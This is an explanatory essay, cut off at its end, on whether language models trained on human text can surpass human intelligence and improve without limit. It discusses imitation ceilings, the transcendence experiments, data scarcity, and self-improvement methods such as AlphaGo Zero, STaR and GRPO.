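# Can a language model trained on human text surpass human intelligence and keep improving without limit?

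## What the question means and how these models are trained

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the models on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about how capable a model trained this way can become. Some expect its abilities to level off at or below the human level. Others expect it to surpass people, and some of those expect each improvement after that to help produce the next.

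People who doubt that a language model can surpass humans argue that a student who only copies a teacher can at best become as good as the teacher, because the student also copies the teacher's errors and gaps. A model that learns by imitating human writing seems to be in the same position. The usual reply is that students do overtake their teachers. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue did some of the things its programmers did at the board, such as working through possible continuations, but far faster and more accurately. A language model might likewise learn general habits of reasoning from people and apply them with fewer mistakes. But Deep Blue's strength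 came mostly from search and very little from copying games, so the example shows that people can build a machine better than themselves at a task but doesn't settle whether imitation can produce one.

The opposite expectation is much older than language models. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry",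 and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

Good's argument starts from a machine that designs machines better than people do. If copying people holds a model at their level, the chain of improvements he describes never starts. If a model does surpass them, each generation must still find enough improvement to keep the chain going, which may or may not happen.

### How developers train a language model

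Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "table" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. Every model has a fixed list of possible tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes two models that anyone can download, with a list of about 128,000 tokens.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in real text. Given "She put the kettle on the", for example, it assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "stove" 0.50 and "table" 0.05, but the writer wrote "table". A formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that "table" would get a slightly higher probability. The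 target is always what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true.

DeepSeek-AI trained the larger of its two models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need close to 190,000 years to read it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Each adjustment of the weights used at most 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least about 350,000 adjustments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

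Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with another question, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore fine-tune it by repeating the guessing exercise on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions followed by good answers. The model still learns by imitation, but from better material than in pre-training.

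In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model tries a mathematics problem with a known answer 16 times and gets it right 4 times, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives an average of 0.25. *DeepSeek-V4* uses group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. Before some rescaling, the right attempts are therefore 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The procedure then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The model doesn't need a written solution to copy, but something does have to judge its answers correctly.

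A verifier is anything that judges a model's outputs, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, a game's rules or another model. When the standard is people's taste, as with the tone of a letter, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. When a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI used simple rules and test cases for tasks that were easy to check. For other tasks, it had the model grade attempts against a written rubric, and trained it to grade well using only a small set of human annotations.

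The company trained a separate specialist in this way for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then combined the specialists into a single model using distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others. Researchers call the model that learns the student and the others its teachers, so distillation fits the old intuition about students and teachers almost literally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, since it needs an existing teacher. But a student of several specialists may still have a wider range of abilities than any one of its teachers.

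### What "trained on human text" covers

"Trained on human text" can mean that a model learned only from human text, or that it started with human text and then learned in other ways. People arguing about a ceiling on these models can easily confuse the two. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players after extensive training on human data. AlphaGo did start by imitating human games, but it then improved by playing against itself. Its victories are therefore good evidence about systems that start with human data, but not about systems trained only on human data.

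The leading models of 2026 were trained on much more than web text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists web text, synthetic data from the company's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and examples of office work that experienced professionals produced for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, includes synthetic text, conversations from users who allow it, and the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data separately from the web documents, code and other material used in pre-training.

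Outsiders can't work out how much of this material people wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the top size band on the official form, more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but neither gives the share of each kind. Some web text is now machine-generated, and DeepSeek-AI filtered out batches of such pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

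The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra computing when models are used, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes keeping a standard training method and focusing on automatically generating checkable tasks and practice environments, which it credits with essentially all of the gains made after pre-training. Because this finding is about a model that had already been pre-trained, it isn't evidence that the same tasks would have worked on a network without pre-training.

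A few researchers have dropped the human-text stage altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a pre-training corpus made up entirely of synthetic text, and compares models with 600 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model pre-trained on web data gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it trailed the SYNTH model by a double-digit margin. Pipelines of this kind commonly generate their synthetic text from sources such as Wikipedia, so these models still depend on some human writing. The debate is over what developers can build on top of it.

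### What "surpass human intelligence" can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that a model can surpass a typical person. Leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine that most people would fail. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, calls their abilities "jagged" because the same systems that answered expert-level science questions had trouble counting the objects in an image. A typical person can count the objects but can't answer the science questions, so even this version of the claim needs to specify which tasks it covers.

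A higher standard is to outperform the best expert in one field. Deep Blue met it in chess but could do nothing else. A language model would meet it in an area of mathematics by settling questions that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to settle. This comparison is now worth taking seriously because *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time of its release.

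Good's definition requires a machine to be better than the best expert in every field. No human comes near this, because experts specialise. Even a system that only equalled the best specialist in each subject would have a wider range than anyone alive. But Good's argument needs only a small part of his definition, since a machine that was better than everyone at designing machines, and at nothing else, could start a chain of machines designing better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a recent forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that also starts with a single skill. Patel predicted that AI would match the best humans at AI research in a couple of months, and he expects this to lead, by 2030 or earlier, to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field.

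Another standard for human intelligence is what people achieve together, since no single expert designs an airliner or builds a leading language model. This standard matters to the intelligence explosion because the designer a machine would have to beat is now a company, with its staff, equipment and accumulated know-how. A model could be a better researcher than anyone at the company and still design worse models than the whole company does. The comparison must also specify how many copies of the model are working together, since one copy and a hundred thousand would have very different abilities.

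OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Fast Company's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall well short of Good's ultraintelligence, because it would only have to outperform humans in general at most paid work, rather than the best humans at every intellectual activity.

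### What "without a ceiling" can mean

Taken literally, "without limit" means that ability keeps growing forever. On many tasks that is impossible. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists and no player can improve on it. Computers also need energy and materials, and the supply of both is finite.

A more modest claim is that improvement may have a limit, but nothing sets that limit near the human level. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* defends only this claim. It finds "no theoretical impediment" to exceeding one's teacher, but grants that the language models of early 2025, when the paper was drafted, did not seem to have done this yet.

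The phrase can also mean progress that sustains itself and speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Good's explosion is one such claim. Salvaggio doubts it, though he accepts that reinforcement learning has made models much better at code and mathematics. He thinks those gains come from tasks that a computer can grade, and do not show that models are improving in the other ways they would need to drive their own progress. He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

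How fast AI will progress is a separate question from whether it can surpass human intelligence or keep improving without limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. If progress stopped because of an electricity shortage, that would not be evidence of a ceiling near human ability. Rising investment alone could also take models far beyond human ability, without any self-sustaining process of improvement.

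After Deep Blue won in 1997, a person could reasonably have accepted one of these claims and rejected the other two. The machine had surpassed the best human player, so human ability was not the limit in chess. But no machine could improve beyond perfect play, and human engineers still designed Deep Blue's successors.

The question is easiest to judge in steps. The first is whether imitation limits a model, because such a limit would apply to any model that learned only from people. If there is a way past that limit, the next step is to ask whether a model can produce training data better than the data it started from, and how that process goes wrong. Claims of success then need testing, both for whether training added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable, and for whether the result really beats experts. Scores that stop rising need the same care, since a model can keep improving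 after it reaches the top of a test's range. Without these answers, there is little basis for judging whether AI progress can sustain itself. Energy and physics come last because they limit every approach.

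## Whether imitating human text limits a model to human level

Some claim that a model trained to imitate people can't do better than the people it imitates, a limit called the imitation ceiling. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give a version of this claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but think that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data can't contain them.

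A stronger form of the argument would hold even with unlimited human text. A model gets the best possible score in pre-training when its probabilities for the next word exactly match those of human writers, mistakes included. More data and a larger network would therefore bring the model closer to the people who wrote the text, but the training would not take it beyond them.

This argument conflates what the training goal rewards, what training achieves in practice, and what a finished model writes when it samples each token from its own probabilities. A limit on one does not necessarily limit the others.

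### What the training goal rewards

The pre-training loss is the cross-entropy. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose that half of all writers continue "She put the kettle on the" with "stove", a quarter with "hob" and a quarter with "fire". A model that gives these probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when the next word is "stove" and 2 bits otherwise, an average of 1.5 bits. No predictor can have a lower average loss, because the writers vary. A model that gives "fire" 0.5 and the other two words 0.25 each has an average loss of 1.75 bits.

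The 1.5 bits are the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is. The extra 0.25 bits are the model's divergence from the text (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that the loss of any model splits exactly in this way:

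loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

Training can reduce only the divergence, so researchers call the entropy the irreducible loss. It is the floor in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size. A common form is loss = E + A/N^η, where N is the number of weights, E is the floor, and A and η are fitted constants. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, a network ten times larger had about a third to a half less loss above the floor. They put the floor for recent web text at about 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334). That is roughly 0.46 bits per character of English, the loss of a predictor that gives every correct character a probability of 73%.

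The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and thought it levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the guessing game with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On web text the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, although on poetry it seemed to level off. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates a part of the floor that better context can remove from a subjective part that neither context nor a larger model can remove.

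The floor depends on how much writers vary, not on how much they know, so it isn't a limit on intelligence. A list of fair coin tosses has a floor of one bit per toss no matter who writes it down, and a predictor needs no intelligence to reach it. On other text, reaching the floor would take abilities that no person has.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. A person can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right has to find the factors from the product. If the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines both factors, so a model that could factor it would have zero loss on them. A model that could only guess evenly among the 21 two-digit primes would have a loss of 4.4 bits on the first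 factor. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is so hard that much of modern encryption has relied on that difficulty. Factoring it would still lower a model's training loss.

Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn the results they report by running an experiment, but a model has to predict the results section without running it. An essay may have taken days to write, and the model must predict each word on the spot. Even when the text contains human errors, a model that can predict them need not be as error-prone as the person who made them. Yudkowsky concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding greater ability beyond the human level. He also concludes that the models' task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they came to think as humans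 do.

A commenter on the essay accepts that predicting text has no cap at human level, but disputes both further conclusions. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will receive next, and that task has no upper limit either. Setting perfect text prediction against what people actually do therefore compares an ideal with a real performance. The commenter also argues that knowing a system's goal reveals little about what it will learn with limited resources. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for example, but we can infer very little about their abilities from that. For a model of limited size, the easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to reproduce the reasoning that led to it, which would make the model think more like a person.

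In the comments, Yudkowsky defended a narrower claim, that human ability isn't enough to predict human text perfectly. This claim is right, and it means that the training goal itself doesn't limit a model to human level. A model that predicted the text perfectly would have to be able to do things that the people who wrote it can't. But the reply is right that this gives no estimate of how far any real model will get.

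### What training reaches in practice

Language models surpassed people years ago at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even the smallest model tested, with 125 million weights, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours' work, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it came from the unfamiliar way that models split words. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated people's loss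 from the odds they gave on pairs of tokens.

So people's error at predicting text is well above the lowest possible error, and models trained to imitate human text can do better than people. Yet these same models were much worse than people at most things people use language for. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model can beat humans at guessing the next token and still be poor at planning, and that some of its advantage may come from having stored more general knowledge. Beating humans at prediction is therefore only weak evidence that a model can surpass them at reasoning.

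A model's ability can also improve a lot while its loss barely changes. Suppose the answer in a 1,000-token solution is right only if one particular token is right. A model that raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes nine times as likely to get the answer right, but its average loss falls by only about 0.003 bits per token, which would be hard to see on a graph.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found an effect of this kind in models that predict images piece by piece. As the models grew, their loss levelled off near its lowest possible value. But when the models were fine-tuned to recognise what was in a picture, their performance kept improving with size, with no matching slowdown. The researchers suggest that the "last few bits" of loss may contain important information about meaning. Another of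 their results supports the sceptics. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, a model's success depended mainly on how well it did on problems like those it had trained on. Larger models did better on both, but size gave no additional help in going beyond the training data.

A model's training goal doesn't describe how the trained model works. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the goal of prediction to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. The essay describes research at Anthropic into how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network had learned to count the characters so far, representing the count along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and to compare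 it with the length of the line using an operation like a rotation. This doesn't show that prediction will produce mechanisms better than human reasoning, but it does show that we can't assume a model is limited to human level just because it was trained to predict the next word.

A different objection is that much human knowledge was never written down. According to *Process vs. Product*, an essay arguing that large language models are not close to general intelligence, a model is trained only on finished writing, not on the process that produced it. A published proof usually leaves out the approaches that failed, and a recipe can't fully convey how the dough should feel. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton makes the related point that an infant gains new knowledge from experience as it crawls around and examines its toys, and that language models still could not learn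 this way.

Yudkowsky's argument is a partial answer to this objection, because a model can sometimes predict a text better by working out the process that produced it. But many different processes can produce the same finished text, and training does not reward a model for learning anything that leaves no trace in the text. Less is probably missing in mathematics, where a reader can check a written proof, than in laboratory work or skilled trades. Developers can pay for some of the missing material, as OpenAI did when professionals produced examples of office work to train GPT-6 Astra. The objection is therefore right that there is a limit to what imitation can teach, but that limit varies by subject and has no particular connection to the human level.

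### What ordinary sampling shows

Even a perfect predictor would usually write at a human level when asked for human text. If the first few moves of a chess game look like a beginner's, the most accurate prediction is more beginner's moves, so a model would play badly even if it could predict a grandmaster's moves just as well. A model's output on one prompt is therefore only a lower bound on its ability.

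Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a precise version of this objection in *Transcendence*. They consider several experts who answer the same questions, each equally likely to have written any given answer. A model that learns from them perfectly gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that samples from these averages is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed its largest member, so under these conditions ordinary sampling never beats the best expert, even with unlimited data.

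Real models can do worse than this. Their errors build up as they write, because each new token depends on the tokens they have already written. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) measured this effect in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights and found that large models accumulated error at about the same rate as small ones. The standard remedy is to stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens. This improves the text but makes the model a less faithful imitator of people, because its writing is less varied and the altered probabilities predict human text less accurately.

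Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature usually means raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At a temperature of 0.1, it plays them about 79%, 21% and 1% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the first move.

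### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this change is enough for a model to outperform the players it learned from. They took about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The ratings use the Glicko-2 system, which estimates a player's strength from game results. Each model had 50 million weights and learned only to predict the next character in written records of games. The researchers did not give it a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

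The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. As the theorem predicts, they did not reach that rating with ordinary sampling. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

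Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at an important moment. If different players make different mistakes, the good move may still be the most common one, and a low temperature makes the model choose it more reliably. To test this explanation, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of the model with the 1000 cap in positions from 100 of its games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and it chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Much of the gain in winning chances came from relatively large improvements in a small number of positions.

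Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at the 1500 cap to a lack of variety. In common positions, players' choice of moves varied most in the group capped at 1000, less in the group capped at 1300, and least in the group capped at 1500. If stronger players make fewer scattered mistakes, low temperature has less to remove. This explanation fits the results, and variety among the sources also mattered in a simpler simulated task. But the chess models all stopped at around 1500, so networks of this size, trained in this way, may be unable to play much better whatever games they see.

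The experiment disproves the claim that an imitator can never do better than everyone it imitates. The model with the 1000 cap had no stronger player to copy, no reward for winning and no practice games against itself. But it surpassed only the people in its training data, and was still slightly weaker than the easiest of the three Stockfish levels and far below the hardest, rated about 2140. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

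### Why a vote can beat every voter

Low temperature works because it makes a model act much like a majority vote. Suppose 25 people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98% of the time. A model that has accurately learned how often people give each answer, and always picks the most common one, gives the same answer as the majority. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 is right only 60% of the time, like a person picked at random from the group.

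A majority vote doesn't correct errors that most voters share. Suppose everyone has learned the same wrong answer to 30% of questions, and each person is independently right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that figure. Voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong. If each of the 25 voters is independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

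To illustrate this problem, Silver and Sutton suggest in their essay that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Combining the opinions of everyone alive at the time wouldn't have produced quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world.

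### Three ways to exceed one's sources

Voting is only one way a model can outperform the sources it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, and test each with invented facts. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and created simulated experts who each knew some facts and were wrong about others. The experts' "writing" consisted of simple sentences that each stated one relation between two names. Because the names were new, a model could learn the facts only from these experts.

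Skill denoising works like a vote among experts. In one test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random wrong beliefs about the rest. A small model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. The right answer can be the most common even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because about 20 of them agree on it while the other 80 scatter over many wrong answers. When the model instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

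Skill selection applies when experts know different subjects and mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates them both will score 90%, even with ordinary sampling. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written any given answer.

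In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, gave each expert different areas of knowledge, and varied how strictly experts kept to those areas. At the strictest setting, an expert wrote nothing about clusters it knew nothing about, and at the loosest it wrote down 20% of its mistaken beliefs about them. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. Selection can therefore work where voting fails, because a misconception shared by most people doesn't matter if they rarely write about the subject. But on some topics, many people do write about the subject and confidently repeat the same mistake.

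Skill generalisation means answering a question that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know who wrote a certain book, and another might know where that author was born, but neither alone could say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step examples that each fell within one expert's knowledge. The model then got 34% of two-step questions right when no single expert could answer them, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on simple associations between words. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

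When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its score rose to more than 60%. Writing out the step turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered, so it is closer to selection than to generalisation. The model had learned nearly all of the single facts, but without writing out the step it failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time. A model can therefore learn facts from its training text without being able to combine them reliably, although the models in this experiment were very small by current standards. The three categories also leave out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, and their invented experts are much simpler than real writers.

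### Which meanings of "surpass" imitation can reach

Imitation alone can make a model better than a typical person at many written tasks, because a typical person makes scattered mistakes and knows only a few subjects well. By imitating different specialists in different subjects, a model can also cover a wider range than any individual, though this doesn't make it better than those specialists in their own fields.

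Surpassing the best expert in a field is harder. Voting works best with many sources whose errors are independent, but the leading experts in a subject are few, and they often learned from the same teachers and textbooks. The failed run at the 1500 cap may be an early sign of this problem, though that level is far below expert chess. Generalisation is a more promising route, because the missing step in a hard problem may be in a paper that the experts on that problem have never read. The theory doesn't rule this out, but the chess and invented-fact experiments don't show imitation alone doing it at the level of the best people. Current leading models' achievements don't settle the question either, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, whose effect on ability needs to be tested separately.

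To meet Good's standard of surpassing the best expert in every intellectual activity, a model would need the same success in every subject, including those where much of the knowledge was never written down. Using imitation to surpass what people achieve together is even harder. A model could reach conclusions that no person or organisation had reached by combining parts of the human record that nobody had connected. But where the record leaves a question open, or everyone who wrote about it made the same mistake, the answer has to come from another source, such as an experiment, a calculation or a proof checker.

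## How a model can produce its own training data

The supply of public human text is limited, and developers already train on a sizeable share of it. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for some repeated use of the rest. DeepSeek-AI trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, equal to about a ninth of the estimated stock.

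Epoch AI forecast, with 80% confidence, that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), the paper behind the forecast, gives a median year of 2028, or a year earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, which means training a smaller model on extra text so that it costs less to run. According to The Living Library, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* cites projections that high-quality human text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

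Epoch has previously postponed its estimate of when training text will run out. In 2022 it forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*, but researchers then found ways to get more out of the same text, partly by training on it several times. In April 2024, news outlets warned that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The leader of the study behind those warnings told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

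People keep writing, but human text no longer grows as fast as the web. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Developers can also use other kinds of data. *Will we run out of data?* estimates that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to about 1,350 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times the computing power of those of 2025. It concludes that enough data for them may be hard to find, but that synthetic and non-text data should fill the gap.

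*But won't we run out of data*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a data shortage would only delay progress. Humans learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient learning must be possible, and developers will have plenty of money and talent to look for it. This shows that the shortage isn't a permanent barrier, but not how long the search would take.

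Researchers don't yet know how far synthetic text can replace human text in pre-training. According to the AI Index, as reported by the Living Library, synthetic text has not yet proved a full substitute. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis (Yang, 2026), shows that a model can improve its own pre-training by generating extra text from a fixed collection of human text, without copying a stronger model. The clearest successes come after pre-training, on tasks where the model's output can be checked.

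### The generate-and-check loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human supervision and in which each round builds on the results of the one before. The model may still use outside tools, including a verifier or even a teacher model, as long as the process runs automatically.

One survey describes several ways for a model to get training data. It can select useful material from existing data. Craw4LLM, for example, predicts which web pages will be most useful for pre-training before downloading them. It reached more than 95% of the performance of ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. A model can also act in an environment, for instance by running code, and learn from the results. Or it can write new examples from what it has already learned.

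In the basic loop, the model attempts a set of problems, a verifier checks the attempts, and the developers train the model on the ones that pass before starting again. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems 16 times each, and 20% of its attempts are right. A perfect verifier would keep 3,200 of the 16,000 solutions. After training on them, the model should be right more often. It may also solve a few problems that it failed all 16 times before, and those solutions become training data for the next round.

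The model wrote all 3,200 solutions itself, so only the selection adds new information. Whether that is enough to improve the model depends on how good its attempts are and how reliable the check is.

### Self-play and checked reasoning

The most famous example of such a loop is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go from the rules alone, without human examples. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2017. Its neural network started with random weights and played against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were good and who was likely to win. The search usually found a better move than the one the network rated highest before the search.

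AlphaGo Zero trained on moves chosen by a search, which were usually stronger than the moves its neural network would have chosen alone. The network learned to predict those moves and which player went on to win. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

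AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players without imitating anyone. It learned by playing against itself, and Go suits that method unusually well. The rules determine exactly who won each finished game, a new game takes only computing time, and a copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength. Most questions people ask a language model have none of these advantages.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in 2022 with a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They had a language model write out its reasoning for questions that people had written and answered, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. When the model got an answer wrong, they told it the right one and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. On a test of common-sense questions, the model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30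 times its size.

STaR throws failed attempts away, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also learns from them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek-AI uses, gives each attempt an "advantage" that determines how far training raises or lowers its probability. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, write it in this form for attempt i in a group of G attempts at one problem:

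Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward (usually 1 or 0), std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example of 4 right attempts out of 16, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the differences of +0.75 and −0.25 from the average become advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

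Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes sound steps in failed solutions less likely and pointless steps in successful ones more likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but this is an inefficient way to find out which steps mattered.

When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that is right 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. The advantages are also zero when every attempt succeeds, so the method works best on problems that the model solves only sometimes.

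Shi and colleagues address the failures with a method similar to STaR. They show the model the correct answer, have it reason toward it, and use the hinted model as a teacher for the same model without the hint. On undergraduate chemistry questions, the open model Qwen3-8B started at 41.5%. Its best score within ten hours of training was 73.9% with GRPO and 82.9% with the hints. The advantage was much smaller in biology, where the scores were 68.1% and 69.0%. The hints also require a known answer, so they can't help with a problem nobody has solved.

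### Models that write their own problems

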